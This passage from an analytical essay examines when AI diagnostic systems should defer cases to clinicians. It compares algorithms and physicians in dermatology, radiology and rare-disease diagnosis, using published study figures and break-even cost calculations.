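If the system acts on a single diagnosis, the physicians' advantage on inadequate images is just above the 5 points needed to break even. But the algorithm's 32.9% is uncertain by about 4 points either way, so the true advantage could easily be below 5. If the system only suggests three possibilities for someone to check, the algorithm does better on both kinds of image.

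The physicians scored slightly higher on the inadequate images. Blur can't have helped them, so the two groups of images probably contained different lesions. The published figures imply that about 11% of the adequate images showed a suspected cancer, compared with 8% of the inadequate ones. If the inadequate images showed easier lesions, poor quality lowered the algorithm's score by even more than the table suggests.

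Sorting the images with the algorithm's own software may have picked out images that were hard for this algorithm in particular. That weakens the study as a test of image quality in general, but it is closer to a strength for studying deferral, because a working system would have to sort images with the same kind of score.

The physicians were also inexperienced. Two had just qualified, two were first-year residents, and the other two had one and three years of clinical experience. Dermatologists might have had a larger advantage. However, the five specialists who voted on the correct diagnoses dropped 24 images they could not diagnose, mostly because of blur. This removed the worst photographs, on which physicians might have had no advantage.

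A doctor may not have been needed to fix much of the problem in detecting cancer. At the setting meant to catch most cancers, the algorithm found 74.1% of them in adequate images and 52.6% in inadequate ones. But it correctly identified more of the harmless lesions in inadequate images, 82.7% compared with 73.1% in adequate ones, and its AUC fell only from 0.810 to 0.784. It could still rank lesions by risk nearly as well, but it gave inadequate images lower risk scores, so fewer of them crossed the cut-off. A lower cut-off for those images would catch some of the missed cancers but also cause more false alarms.

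Asking for a better photograph may take even less effort, since a patient who has just photographed a mole can usually do so again. Han and colleagues cite an automated check that rejects half of the poor-quality images while keeping 80% of the good ones.

### Diseases missing from the model's list

No cut-off can rescue a model that has to choose from a list without the right answer on it. A typical classifier computes a score *z* for each disease on its list and converts the scores into probabilities. With eight diseases, the probability of disease *k* is

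*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / (exp(*z*₁) + … + exp(*z*₈))

These eight probabilities always add up to 100%. If the picture shows psoriasis and psoriasis isn't on the list, the model still divides the 100% among the eight listed diseases and answers with the one that gets the largest share. More training pictures of those eight diseases won't change this.

The 2019 contest tested whether algorithms could recognise such cases. Entrants had training images of eight kinds of lesion, but the test also included scars, eczema, psoriasis, infections and other conditions, for which the right answer was a ninth option, "not trained". These cases made up about a quarter of the test (2,047 of 8,238 images), according to *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification*.

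Some entrants tried to spot these images from the model's uncertainty, using entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ

The entropy is 3 bits if the model spreads its probability evenly over eight diseases, and about 0.6 bits if it puts 93% on one disease and 1% on each of the others. The method works only if the model spreads its probability widely when it is shown an unknown disease. Many scars and rashes are pink, and so are most basal cell carcinomas, a common skin cancer. A model can therefore give a scar a high probability of being a carcinoma, which produces low entropy and no warning. The top 25 algorithms classified 44% of scars as basal cell carcinoma.

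The winning team collected extra pictures of healthy skin, warts and cysts to teach its system a "none of these" category, but the system recognised only 1.6% of the unknown diseases.

Eighteen dermatologists took the same test on a sample of the images, in sets of 30. The table shows how often they and the algorithms were right.

| Lesion | Dermatologists | All algorithms | Top three algorithms | Dermatologists minus top three |
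|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actinic keratosis | 43% | 44% | 83% | −40 points |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 70% | 80% | 91% | −21 points |
| Benign keratosis | 48% | 37% | 43% | +5 points |
| Dermatofibroma | 50% | 33% | 73% | −23 points |
| Melanoma | 62% | 58% | 70% | −8 points |
| Mole | 56% | 76% | 76% | −20 points |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 65% | 31% | 62% | +3 points |
| Vascular lesion | 83% | 46% | 79% | +4 points |
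| Not trained | 26% | 6% | 1% | +25 points |

A 25-point advantage is five times the break-even figure. But the dermatologists got credit for choosing "not trained" without having to name the disease. Someone who chose it because a lesion was obviously a scar got the same credit as someone who had no idea what the lesion was. And roughly three times out of four, the dermatologists put an unknown disease into one of the eight familiar categories, as the algorithms did.

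The dermatologists' largest leads over the average algorithm were on two lesion types from the list, vascular lesions (37 points) and squamous cell carcinomas (34). Vascular lesions had fewer than 300 training images. The top three algorithms nearly closed both gaps. Better modelling evidently helped with rare diseases that had some training examples but did nothing for those with none.

### Whether the system could have found the right cases to hand over

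To benefit from those 25 points, a system must first find the unknown diseases. On average, the top 25 algorithms flagged 11% of them as "not trained", about the same as random guessing among nine answers. They also flagged some familiar lesions, from about 2% of moles to 8% of squamous cell carcinomas. In the mix of lesions planned for the dermatologists' test, only about 40% of the flagged cases would have been diseases absent from training.

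Suppose a clinic uses one of the top three algorithms and sends such flagged cases to a dermatologist. On familiar lesions in that mix, the top three algorithms were right about 75% of the time and the dermatologists about 60%. If a share *p* of the flagged cases is truly unknown, the dermatologist's average advantage is

25*p* − 15(1 − *p*)

This gain reaches 5 points only when *p* is at least one half. At 40% it is 1 point, which is too little to justify handing over. The familiar lesions that get flagged are probably harder for the algorithm than most, which would raise the gain somewhat.

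Counting every error equally also obscures which errors are serious. The top 25 algorithms classified 47% of the unknown diseases as cancers, although most were harmless. A clinic that relied on these classifications would have biopsied many scars and rashes. We can't tell whether dermatologists would have ordered fewer biopsies, because their 26% figure doesn't show which wrong answers they gave.

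### Naming the disease, or only saying whether it is cancer

A set of 340 photographs from Chile tested dermatologists on diagnoses beyond the algorithm's list. The set came from 281 consecutive patients who photographed their own lesions and then spoke to a dermatologist by video (Krakowski, Kim and colleagues, 2024, *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*). Han and colleagues (2022) ran Model Dermatology on the photographs. Its first answer was right for 46.5%, compared with 60.1% for dermatologists in an earlier test.

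They attribute the gap to the 35 images of diseases outside the algorithm's list, all of which counted as errors, but these made up only 10.3% of the set. If dermatologists named them as often as they named everything else, they would account for about 6 of the 13.6 points. Even if dermatologists got all 35 right, more than 3 points would remain. The patients, country and type of photograph also differed from those in the algorithm's usual tests, and any of these differences could explain the rest. The marking also favored the dermatologists somewhat, since the right answer was usually another dermatologist's opinion.

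A disease absent from training causes less trouble when the model only has to classify a lesion as cancer or not. Han, Moon and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of deep neural networks*, tested an earlier skin-cancer algorithm on 10,426 biopsied cases from Severance Hospital in Seoul. Five of the diseases were absent from its training data, including Kaposi sarcoma and Merkel cell carcinoma. The algorithm could not name these diseases, but it could still rate them as high risk by misclassifying them as a cancer it was trained on.

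Including the unknown diseases and a few very rare ones lowered the AUC from 0.870 to 0.863, but they made up only 1% of the cases and could hardly have changed the overall figure much. By a rough calculation, the AUC for the 68 cancers among them was about 0.74, which is clearly worse than for the others but much better than guessing. For diseases like these, the human advantage may depend on whether the system has to name the disease or only decide who needs a biopsy.

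### Seeing the photograph or seeing the patient

The Severance study also shows how much experts' performance depends on the information they are given. Before each biopsy, one of 65 physicians had examined the patient and recorded a diagnosis. For 1,320 of the cases, Han and colleagues showed 44 other dermatologists only the photographs.

| | First diagnosis right | Right diagnosis among top three |
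|---|---|---|
| Physicians who examined the patient | 68.1% | 77.3% |
| Algorithm | 49.5% | 69.5% |
| Dermatologists with photographs only | 37.7% | 53.4% |

Judged by their first diagnosis, experts outperform the AI by 18.6 points when they see the patient and trail it by 11.8 points when they see only the photographs. That 30-point difference is larger than any effect of an unfamiliar clinic or a blurred image described above. The extra information from seeing the patient probably explains most of the difference, but it may not explain all of it, because different people made the two sets of diagnoses and dermatologists rarely work from photographs alone. The same kind of advantage exists well outside dermatology.

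Forwarding a flagged image for a dermatologist to read on screen may therefore make the diagnosis worse, while booking the patient an appointment may make it better. When the question was only whether the lesion was cancer, the published figures imply that the examining physicians' first diagnoses were wrong in about 7.4% of all cases and the algorithm's answers in 13.2%. This 5.8-point advantage just clears the 5-point threshold for a $20 judgement, but a $100 appointment would need 25 points. These thresholds assume that each error costs $400. A missed melanoma costs far more, so the higher price may be easy to justify for cancer.

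All the patients had a biopsy, so the comparison leaves out lesions that physicians had dismissed as harmless and can't measure how many of those were cancers.

The length of the algorithm's list affected the comparison too. The algorithm chose among 178 diseases, but the test contained only 32. When the researchers limited it to those 32, its top three answers included the right disease more often than those of the physicians who had examined the patients. A shorter list makes familiar cases easier, but it also leaves more patients with a disease that isn't on it, and a test without such patients doesn't measure the resulting errors.

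A doctor's experience matters even when every doctor can examine the patient. *Augmenting the accuracy of trainee doctors in diagnosing skin lesions* (Kim, Na and colleagues, 2022) reports on 144 new cases at two Korean hospitals. The senior dermatologists' first diagnosis was right in 61.8% of cases, the algorithm's in 53.5% and the trainees' in 46.5%. Handing cases over to senior dermatologists would have raised accuracy by about 8 percentage points, while trainees would have lowered it by 7.

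### Patients with darker skin

Patients with dark skin may be novel inputs for a model trained on few pictures of dark skin. Dermatologists describe skin colour with the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type 1, the palest, to type 6, the darkest. Han and colleagues say their 2022 study did not assess darker skin in detail, and its three clinical collections covered only types 1 to 4. The 2019 contest had no labels for skin tone, so its results can't be divided that way.

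An algorithm can do reasonably well on patients of colour. The review *Artificial intelligence for skin cancer detection and classification for clinical environment* describes an app whose first answer was right for 75.1% of these patients in a clinical study, close to its 76.9% on stored images. Both figures are for the app alone.

Clinicians could have the same weakness as the models. Kim and colleagues suggest that dermatologists may be less accurate with patients from populations they don't usually treat, and that a model trained on those populations could help them. Handing over a lesion on dark skin makes sense if it goes to a dermatologist in Lagos, who has seen far more dark skin than most training sets contain. It may gain nothing if it goes to one in Seoul, who may have seen very little. If the model's training data lacked dark skin and the available clinician has no experience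 with it either, the practical remedy is to find a clinician who does or to collect better training data.

### A newer model and 652 physicians

The algorithms discussed so far all date from 2021 or earlier. PanDerm is a newer foundation model, which its developers trained on a broad collection of skin images before adapting it to particular tasks. *A General-Purpose Multimodal Foundation Model for Dermatology* (2024) reports that it beat clinicians by 10.2% at detecting early melanoma. A separate test of whether PanDerm helps clinicians used the 1,511 images from the 2018 contest, according to *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*.

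In *Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings*, a French-led team gave PanDerm a harder test (Anriot, Thomas and colleagues, 2026). They assembled 1,117 cases with clinical photographs, dermoscopic images and patient information, and deliberately included rare and atypical tumours. The study's 652 physicians each judged samples of 100 cases, choosing among nine categories.

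| | Right diagnosis | Experts' advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with more than 10 years' experience | 74.2% | |
| PanDerm, images only | 72.2% | +2.0 points |
| PanDerm, images and patient information | 66.3% | +7.9 points |
| Older neural network | 56.7% | +17.5 points |

The experts beat every model, but their lead over the best one is below the 5-point threshold. Physicians with 3 to 10 years of experience matched that model, and those with less than 3 years did worse. A hospital that replaced the older network with PanDerm would lose most of its reason to hand cases over to experts. The newer networks had the same effect on distorted photographs.

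The version of PanDerm given patient information along with images scored about 6 points lower than the version given only images. Giving a model access to the patient's records therefore doesn't automatically remove the clinician's advantage.

PanDerm did better than the physicians overall on the simpler question of whether a lesion was malignant. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) gives its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, as 0.82, compared with 0.65 for the physicians. The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* instead gives 65% as the physicians' specificity, so one of the two may have mislabelled the figure. The ASCO Post also reports that the experts found the largest share of cancers. A clinic most concerned about missing cancers could therefore prefer the experts even where PanDerm makes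 fewer errors in total.

The overall scores mix rare and atypical tumours with ordinary ones. The experts' 2-point lead could come from a large advantage on a few unusual tumours, which would justify handing those to experts, or from a small advantage on all tumours, which would not justify handing them over.

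## Hard radiology cases and rare diseases

Researchers have compared general-purpose AI models with doctors at diagnosing cases that many doctors find difficult, using both scans and written case histories. Radiologists were far ahead on scans in 2025, but had lost much of their lead in accuracy by 2026. On written cases, the models have usually done better than doctors, even on diseases that most doctors never see.

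### Fifty difficult scans

Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, tested five models on 24 CT scans, 13 MRI scans and 13 X-rays. Radiologists and trainees from several institutions had submitted the cases. From these, two board-certified radiologists looked for complex cases with a single clear diagnosis that a reader could reach from one image, and took only kinds of case that both had seen in the previous five years.

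Four board-certified radiologists and four trainees gave one diagnosis per scan, without seeing the patient's history. An exact answer earned one point and a partly correct answer half a point. The radiologists scored 83% and the trainees 45%. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, November 2025) added results for a newer Google model on the same scans.

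| Model | Score | Radiologists' lead | Trainees' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1% | +82 points | +44 points |
| Grok-4 | 12% | +71 points | +33 points |
| OpenAI o3 | 23% | +60 points | +22 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | +54 points | +16 points |
| GPT-5 | 30% | +53 points | +15 points |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, one run on Google's website | 51% | +32 points | −6 points |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, average of three runs with more reasoning | 57% | +26 points | −12 points |

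Even the radiologists' smallest lead is about five times the 5 points needed to break even at the costs used earlier. Because the scores include half points, they aren't exactly the share of correct diagnoses, but that could hardly change the conclusion.

The trainees' published score of 45% is less certain, because their scores by type of scan (57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays) average 56% over the 50 cases. If 56% is right, Gemini 3.0 Pro was roughly level with the trainees in November and hadn't overtaken them. The radiologists' scores by type of scan average 87%, compared with their published 83%, but this difference matters much less.

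The two radiologists' choice of cases probably helped the human readers. They excluded scans with many possible explanations, where specialists might have disagreed, and every case was of a kind they knew from recent experience. The exam therefore tests readers on difficult images more than on rare diseases. For example, one scan showed appendicitis, which GPT-5 mistook for a piece of bowel sliding inside the next.

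Many of the models' mistakes began with what they detected in the image. One patient had a ureterocele, a ballooning at the lower end of the tube that drains a kidney. GPT-5 missed it and reported cysts in both kidneys, though the kidneys looked normal. It also tended to misdiagnose unusual chest conditions as pneumonia or a clot in the lung, perhaps because public image collections contain many examples of both. Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from low to high lengthened its average response from 10 seconds to 66 but raised its score only from 25% to 26%, whereas people had gained a lot from a longer look at rotated objects.

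*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) found that some systems' answers did not depend on the X-ray. Three board-certified radiologists were more accurate than every system tested on a balanced set of cases. A model may do well on a multiple-choice test by relying on the wording of the questions, so MedGemma's lead over radiology residents, described earlier, may overstate how well it reads X-rays.

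### Near-parity on 200 new cases

The laboratory behind the exam released a second version in July 2026, which tested 16 models on 200 cases. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that a panel of radiologists came first on the main score, but that Gemini 3 Pro almost matched them on plain accuracy.

Gemini 3 Pro was eight months old by then, and it had trailed the radiologists by 26 to 32 points on the first 50 cases. Unless Google had greatly improved the model since, most of the change must have come from the new cases or the new panel. The second set may contain more cases that radiologists also get wrong, as in version B of the earlier invented example. The same model can be far behind specialists on one set of hard scans and nearly level on another, so a hospital would have to measure the gap on the scans its own system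 flags.

The main score takes confidence into account. Readers rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 4, or say "I don't know", which scores zero. A correct answer given with full confidence earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10, so the maximum for the 200 cases is 2,000. Radiologists scored 988.7, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

This scoring can reverse a ranking by accuracy. Suppose one reader gets 100 cases right and 20 wrong, always with full confidence, and says "I don't know" to the other 80, for a score of 1,000 − 200 = 800 points. A second reader answers everything with full confidence and gets 110 right and 90 wrong, for a score of 1,100 − 900 = 200. The second reader made more correct diagnoses but would be much more dangerous if nobody checked the answers. Several of the real models would have scored much higher if they had declined to answer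 more often. Models with public weights and models trained specially for medicine were among the worst at declining.

### When a model should say "I don't know"

The scoring rule also sets a threshold for answering. Let *c* be the points at stake and *p* the chance that the answer is right. If the points rise in proportion to the stated confidence, the expected score is

*c* · *p* − *c* · (1 − *p*) = *c*(2*p* − 1)

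This is positive whenever *p* is above one half, and it grows with *c*. A reader who only wanted points would therefore claim full confidence in any answer with a better than even chance, say "I don't know" to the rest, and never use the middle ratings. So the score rewards a reader for knowing which answers are more likely wrong than right, but gives little reason to report a 60% chance as 60%.

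A real deferral system needs a different threshold, one that depends on the radiologist's accuracy. At the costs used earlier, if the radiologist gets 90% of such cases right, the model should answer only when it is at least 85% likely to be right. If the radiologist gets 60% right, the threshold falls to 55%.

The second version also has an index of readiness to hand over, which combines how reliable the model's own answers are, how many cases it answers alone and how well it hands over the uncertain ones. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 came first. The index has to count the cases answered alone because a model could otherwise look perfectly safe by answering almost nothing. But a model's uncertainty, like a novelty score, doesn't show whether a radiologist would do better, and this matters more when the model and the radiologist are almost equally accurate.

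### Rare for a doctor, familiar to a model

A rare disease affects fewer than 1 person in 2,000, and more than 7,000 such diseases are known. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* suggests that language models could have an advantage with these diseases because most clinicians may see only a few cases in a career.

The number of patients with a disease is a poor measure of how novel it is to a language model trained on medical articles. As an invented example, suppose a disease affects 1 patient in 200,000, and a doctor sees 3,000 new patients a year for 30 years. The doctor will see 0.45 cases on average and has about a 64% chance of never seeing one. But researchers may have published 300 articles on the disease, because doctors write up unusual patients. A model trained on those articles has had far more exposure to the disease than the doctor has,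 though only in writing.

Earlier classifiers for X-rays and skin lesions learned each disease from labelled pictures, so they usually had few training examples of rare diseases. A general-purpose model may have learned a lot about ureteroceles from textbooks and still fail to recognise one on a scan, because it was trained on few labelled images of them. The same case can therefore be novel to the model as an image but familiar as a written description.

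Written descriptions can also look unusual without being difficult. *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis* (2025) found similar results in ten languages on 4,917 cases, although the models' training text was mostly English. A detector that flagged text in an uncommon language would have handed many cases to human experts unnecessarily.

Further training can make models worse at diagnosing rare diseases. *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025) compares Deep-DxSearch, a system that searches medical sources while working on a case, with models trained on example diagnoses. It reports that training on examples improved results on familiar kinds of patient but often worsened them on others, such as rare cases from one Shanghai hospital. The researchers suspect that the models had memorised particular links between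 symptoms and diseases, which would make a rare case from a new hospital a novel input for them.

Researchers identify roughly 260 to 280 new rare genetic diseases each year, and a model can't have learned about one that doctors first described after the model's training ended. It may still find the description if it can search the literature. If nobody has described the disease yet, neither the model nor a specialist can find its name there.

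### Five specialists and a system that searches

*An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepRare, a system that relies heavily on searching to diagnose rare diseases. A language model first turns the patient's symptoms into standard terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a catalogue of medical abnormalities. Other components look for articles and similar patients, and the model draws up a list of possible diseases. The system then searches for each disease and checks whether the patient fits. If none fits, it starts again.

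To compare the AI system with doctors, Zhao and colleagues took 200 cases from Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai and dropped 37 because the physicians thought the outpatient notes contained too little information for a diagnosis. Five physicians, each with at least ten years of experience in rare diseases, diagnosed the remaining 163. They could use search engines and reference works but no AI tools. Both the physicians and the AI system were given only the standard terms extracted from the notes, and could each name up to five diseases.

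| | DeepRare | Physicians, average | Human advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis right | 64.4% | 54.6% | −9.8 points |
| Right diagnosis among the five | 78.5% | 65.6% | −12.9 points |

This is a fairly demanding comparison for the model, since the doctors were specialists and had most of their usual reference tools. The hospital's records were private, so the model is unlikely to have trained on the answers. If the hospital had handed all 163 cases to these physicians because the diseases were rare, it would have paid for their judgements and got about 16 more wrong first diagnoses than with the model.

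The physicians did not have the original notes and did not see the patients. A list of terms leaves out when each symptom began and how it developed, which an experienced doctor might use. In the Severance study, physicians who examined patients with skin lesions did far better than colleagues who saw only photographs. DeepRare can also take free text, so fuller notes might have helped it as well as the physicians.

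DeepRare's first diagnosis was right for 78% of one set of published cases but only 29% of rare-disease cases from a Boston hospital. Zhao and colleagues explain that doctors tend to publish typical, well-documented cases. Published cases could also be in a model's training data or turn up in its searches, a concern that researchers try to address by testing models on reworded medical questions. The physicians might have outperformed DeepRare on the Boston cases, but they were not tested on them.

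DeepRare also did better on the least common diseases in the test data. Among diseases with ten or fewer cases, it was right on more than 80% of the cases for 31.8% of the diseases, compared with 23.5% for its core language model, DeepSeek-V3, working alone. The 31.8% figure is slightly inflated if many of those diseases had only one or two cases, because a single lucky answer can then put a disease above 80%. The journal version, *An agentic system for rare disease diagnosis with traceable reasoning* (2026), reports 2,919 diseases in total, down from 3,134 in the earlier version, but the same overall accuracy.

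### How much of the lead belongs to the language model

Searching accounts for much of DeepRare's success. On five public collections, GPT-4o's first diagnosis was right in 26.1% of cases when it ran alone and 54.7% when it ran inside DeepRare. DeepSeek-V3 rose from 27.0% to 56.9%. A hospital using a plain chatbot shouldn't expect DeepRare's results against the five specialists.

Older software may also diagnose rare diseases better than a plain language model. *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* (2026) compared the two on 5,213 published case reports and found the older rare-disease programs more accurate. Zhao and colleagues found language models ahead on average, but on one of their datasets an older program, PubCaseFinder, beat every language model working alone. If a chatbot struggles with a rare disease, it makes sense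 to try one of these programs before assuming that the case needs a person.

*A phenotype-based AI pipeline outperforms human experts in differentially diagnosing rare diseases* reports a test of another specialised program, PhenoBrain, against 50 specialist physicians on 75 cases. PhenoBrain's top three suggestions included the right disease in 61.3% of cases, more than the specialists managed. Combining its suggestions with theirs raised the figure to 76.8%, so the specialists evidently identified some diseases that the program missed.

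That is a reason to consult both rather than give rare cases to the doctors instead. Combining them also takes the doctor's time on every case, as averaging mammogram readings does, and someone still has to choose from the longer list. Wrong AI advice has misled clinicians on rare cancers, so part of the gain could be lost in that choice.

### Children, emergency patients and teaching cases

Comparing common with rare diseases comes closest to testing the rule. If rarity were a good reason to hand a case over, doctors should do better relative to AI models as diseases become rarer. Launes, Esteller-Cucala and colleagues (2026) tested language models and 78 clinicians on real clinical notes from 50 common and rare paediatric cases. The most advanced models did better than the clinicians, especially on rare diseases.

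DxGPT, a diagnostic tool built on a language model, showed a similar pattern in a comparison with staff from a children's hospital. Clinicians were right on 79% of common diseases and DxGPT on 71%, a gap of 8 points. On rare diseases, the gap was 1 point, with clinicians right on 50% and DxGPT on 49%. At the costs used earlier, a hospital would hand the common cases to clinicians and leave the rare ones to the model, which is the reverse of the usual policy of handing over novel cases. Fifty cases are too few to show that a hospital should do this, but they don't support the usual policy either.

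Launes and colleagues also counted how often either the clinician or the model found the right diagnosis, and this combined rate was well above what either achieved alone. Contemporary Pediatrics (2026) quotes Launes as saying that AI works best when clinicians repeatedly "gather, verify, and curate the evolving clinical picture", and accuracy scores don't capture that work.

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026, *Science*) tested OpenAI's o1 on 76 patients from a Boston emergency department. The model and two attending physicians worked from the same written records. Using only what staff knew when the patient arrived, o1 gave an exact or very close diagnosis in 67% of cases, against 55% and 50% for the physicians. By the time of admission to hospital, the figures were 82% for o1 and 79% and 70% for the physicians, so o1's lead over the better physician fell from nine patients to two.

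The study covered ordinary emergency patients, so it can't show what happens with rare diseases. It does suggest that when a case is hard because there is too little information, that isn't automatically a reason to prefer a doctor working from the same text. A doctor at the bedside could learn more by asking a question or pressing on the patient's abdomen.

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, had the largest lead over physicians. It uses a language model to simulate a panel of doctors who debate what to ask and which tests to order. It correctly diagnosed 85.5% of a set of difficult teaching cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 20% for practising physicians. But these physicians were mostly generalists, and they worked without search engines, colleagues or reference books. In a hospital, they would have looked things up or called a specialist.

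The 65-point gap is therefore weak evidence of how a properly equipped expert would do if handed a case. The five specialists in the DeepRare comparison could search the literature, and they trailed the AI system by about 10 points. The two tests used different cases and systems, so we can't attribute the whole difference between the gaps to experience and aids, but experience and aids should matter most for diseases that a doctor has only read about.

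Models do worse when asked to list everything a patient might have. Rao and colleagues tested 21 models on 29 written cases. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports high accuracy on the final diagnosis but weaker results on these early lists. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *Large language models (LLMs) performed poorly in navigating early clinical diagnostic uncertainty*, every model failed more than 80% of the questions about the lists, with any answer that wasn't fully correct counted as a failure. That rate covers only the models, and a doctor's list might also fail such a strict standard. The early list still matters for deferral, because a clinic usually decides who should handle a case before all the test results are in.

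### Who did the seeing

The strong results on written cases depend on someone having already examined the patient, noticed that the child's head was small or the skin unusually stretchy, and written it down. In the scan test, the model had to find the abnormality itself, and GPT-5 often failed to do so. If a doctor had written "ballooning at the lower end of the ureter", the model would have had a much easier task.

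This probably explains a good part of the difference between the two sets of results, although no study has tested it by giving the same models the same patients in both forms. The scan tests also tested specialists on kinds of images they knew well, while the teaching cases tested generalists on unfamiliar diseases. Whatever the causes, doing well on written records doesn't show that a model can replace the person who wrote them.

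It also means that handing over only part of a diagnosis may be useful. A radiologist could check what is visible in the scan and leave the model to search for diseases that fit. That would save the radiologist time if describing the image takes less effort than identifying the disease. None of the comparisons here measured the time or accuracy of this arrangement.

### When a test is worth more than an opinion

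Zhao and colleagues asked three rare-disease specialists to examine 200 cases in which all five of DeepRare's suggestions were wrong. In 41% of them, the system's reasoning was sensible but gave too much weight to a vague sign or too little to a telling one. In one case, it overweighted a common antibody and underweighted a very low enzyme level that pointed to the right disease. A specialist who knows which signs matter might correct such mistakes.

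In another 38.5%, DeepRare had confused two diseases with nearly the same symptoms. Cornelia de Lange syndrome, for example, closely resembles a disorder caused by changes in the CTCF gene. The specialists judged that the standard terms alone couldn't separate such pairs. Even an experienced doctor given the same list would face the same problem.

A genetic test can separate them. For 168 Xinhua patients with sequencing data, DeepRare's first diagnosis was right in 39.9% of cases from symptoms alone and 69.1% with the genetic data. At a hospital in Hunan, accuracy rose from 33.3% to 63.6%. These gains of about 30 points are much larger than any difference between DeepRare and the five physicians.

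At $400 per error, a 29-point gain would justify a test costing up to about $117 per patient. A missed rare disease usually costs far more than $400, since patients often spend over five years going from one referral to the next and may have treatments they don't need. A realistic cost per error would therefore justify a much more expensive test. A system that can only answer or hand over the case could not ask for such a test, or for a sharper photograph of a mole.

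### Cases that experts had already failed to solve

Handing cases to human experts has already failed for some patients. Roughly half of people with a suspected rare disease still have no clear genetic diagnosis after extensive testing and specialist review. In a study described in OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026), experts used one of the company's reasoning models to re-examine 376 unsolved cases and found leads for 18 diagnoses, or just under 5%.

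The model received standard symptom terms, selected notes and a filtered list of genetic variants, often with data from both parents. LabMedica's *AI reasoning model generates diagnostic leads for unresolved rare disease cases* says that the model only proposed explanations. A diagnosis counted only after clinicians weighed the evidence, a certified laboratory confirmed the variant and the care team told the family.

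Specialists had already failed on every one of these patients, so five percent is a better result than it sounds. But researchers had published new links between genes and diseases in the meantime, so specialists might also have solved some cases by looking again, and the study doesn't show how many. A second review by people alone would have been the right comparison, but an expensive one, because each case can involve thousands of variants or more and most reviews would have found nothing. A model can repeat the search whenever the literature changes and pass only the promising leads to an expert, who spends time on a specific gene that a laboratory can check.

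## Problems designed so that memory does not help

Language models do well on rare diseases partly because doctors have written about those diseases. To test models on problems where recalling training text doesn't help, researchers have created medical questions whose usual answer is wrong and puzzle games that come without instructions. People did better on both at first, but the best models caught up on the games about six months after the games were released.

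### Medical questions with a misleading clue

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduces mARC-QA, a set of 100 multiple-choice questions designed to test for the Einstellung effect, the tendency to apply a familiar method to a problem that needs a different one. Psychologists have studied this effect in people since the 1940s. The team suspected that language models have a similar weakness because they learn by predicting which words usually come next. They kept a question only if at least two of three physicians thought a new medical graduate could reasonably answer it, so wrong answers should seldom come from missing knowledge.

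One question describes a patient who has no brain and takes an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents clots and makes bleeding more likely. A brain bleed is impossible, but it looks like the obvious answer because medical texts so often mention anticoagulants and brain bleeds together. On a question about a lethargic patient without a brain, GPT-4o argued that an abnormal EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, pointed to possible bleeding. Nobody without a brain could have a normal EEG, so the abnormal result was not evidence of bleeding. The right answer was to ask for more history, since the patient might always have been lethargic.

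Other questions put a test result just past the usual cut-off for treatment and then describe circumstances in which that cut-off doesn't apply. In one about measuring blood pressure on an amputated limb, OpenAI's o1 proposed using a special forehead cuff, which doesn't exist.

Five physicians took the test online with a two-hour limit. The models answered each question 15 times.

| | Right answers | Physicians' lead |
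|---|---|---|
| Five physicians, average | 66% | |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52% | +14 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50% | +16 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50% | +16 points |
| o1 | 48% | +18 points |

All four leads are well above the 5 points needed to break even at the costs used earlier. But the physicians' average has a standard error of 5.3 points, so their true lead over DeepSeek-R1 could be roughly 4 to 24 points.

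The bigger problem is that the team wrote the questions to exploit a suspected weakness of language models. The team concedes that doctors are unlikely to meet such cases in practice, so a 14-point lead on these questions is a poor estimate of the lead on the unusual patients who come to a clinic.

On 20 of the questions, at least three of the five physicians were wrong. The five averaged 36% on those questions, against 51% for DeepSeek-R1. On the other 80 they averaged 73%, and the published figures imply about 52% for DeepSeek-R1. Selecting questions that physicians missed was bound to lower their score, but the model's score hardly changed, so its mistakes seem to have had little to do with theirs. A second opinion would therefore be valuable, provided someone could tell which of the two was right.

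The model's confidence doesn't help much with that. Kim and colleagues ran each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by up to ten days between runs, which makes no medical difference, and measured confidence by how well the answers agreed. Even the best models were overconfident. On the 20 questions that most physicians missed, DeepSeek-R1 was consistently right on nine and consistently wrong on eight.

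The researchers suggest that models could defer to clinicians in unusual scenarios. But a novelty score might miss these scenarios, because the drugs and symptoms are familiar and only their combination is unusual. Such a score might also have missed the new ImageNet photographs.

Nobody seems to have published mARC-QA scores for 2026 models. A model would need only 9 more right answers per 100 than DeepSeek-R1 to cut the physicians' lead to the break-even point. *MedEinst* (2026), a later test built around the same effect, found the weakness in models newer than those in the table. Some models never mentioned the decisive evidence in their reasoning. More advanced ones such as GPT-5 noticed it but invented a biological mechanism to make it fit the wrong diagnosis. This analysis covers only the models' failures, so it doesn't show how often they fail or whether a doctor would have done better.

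### Games without instructions

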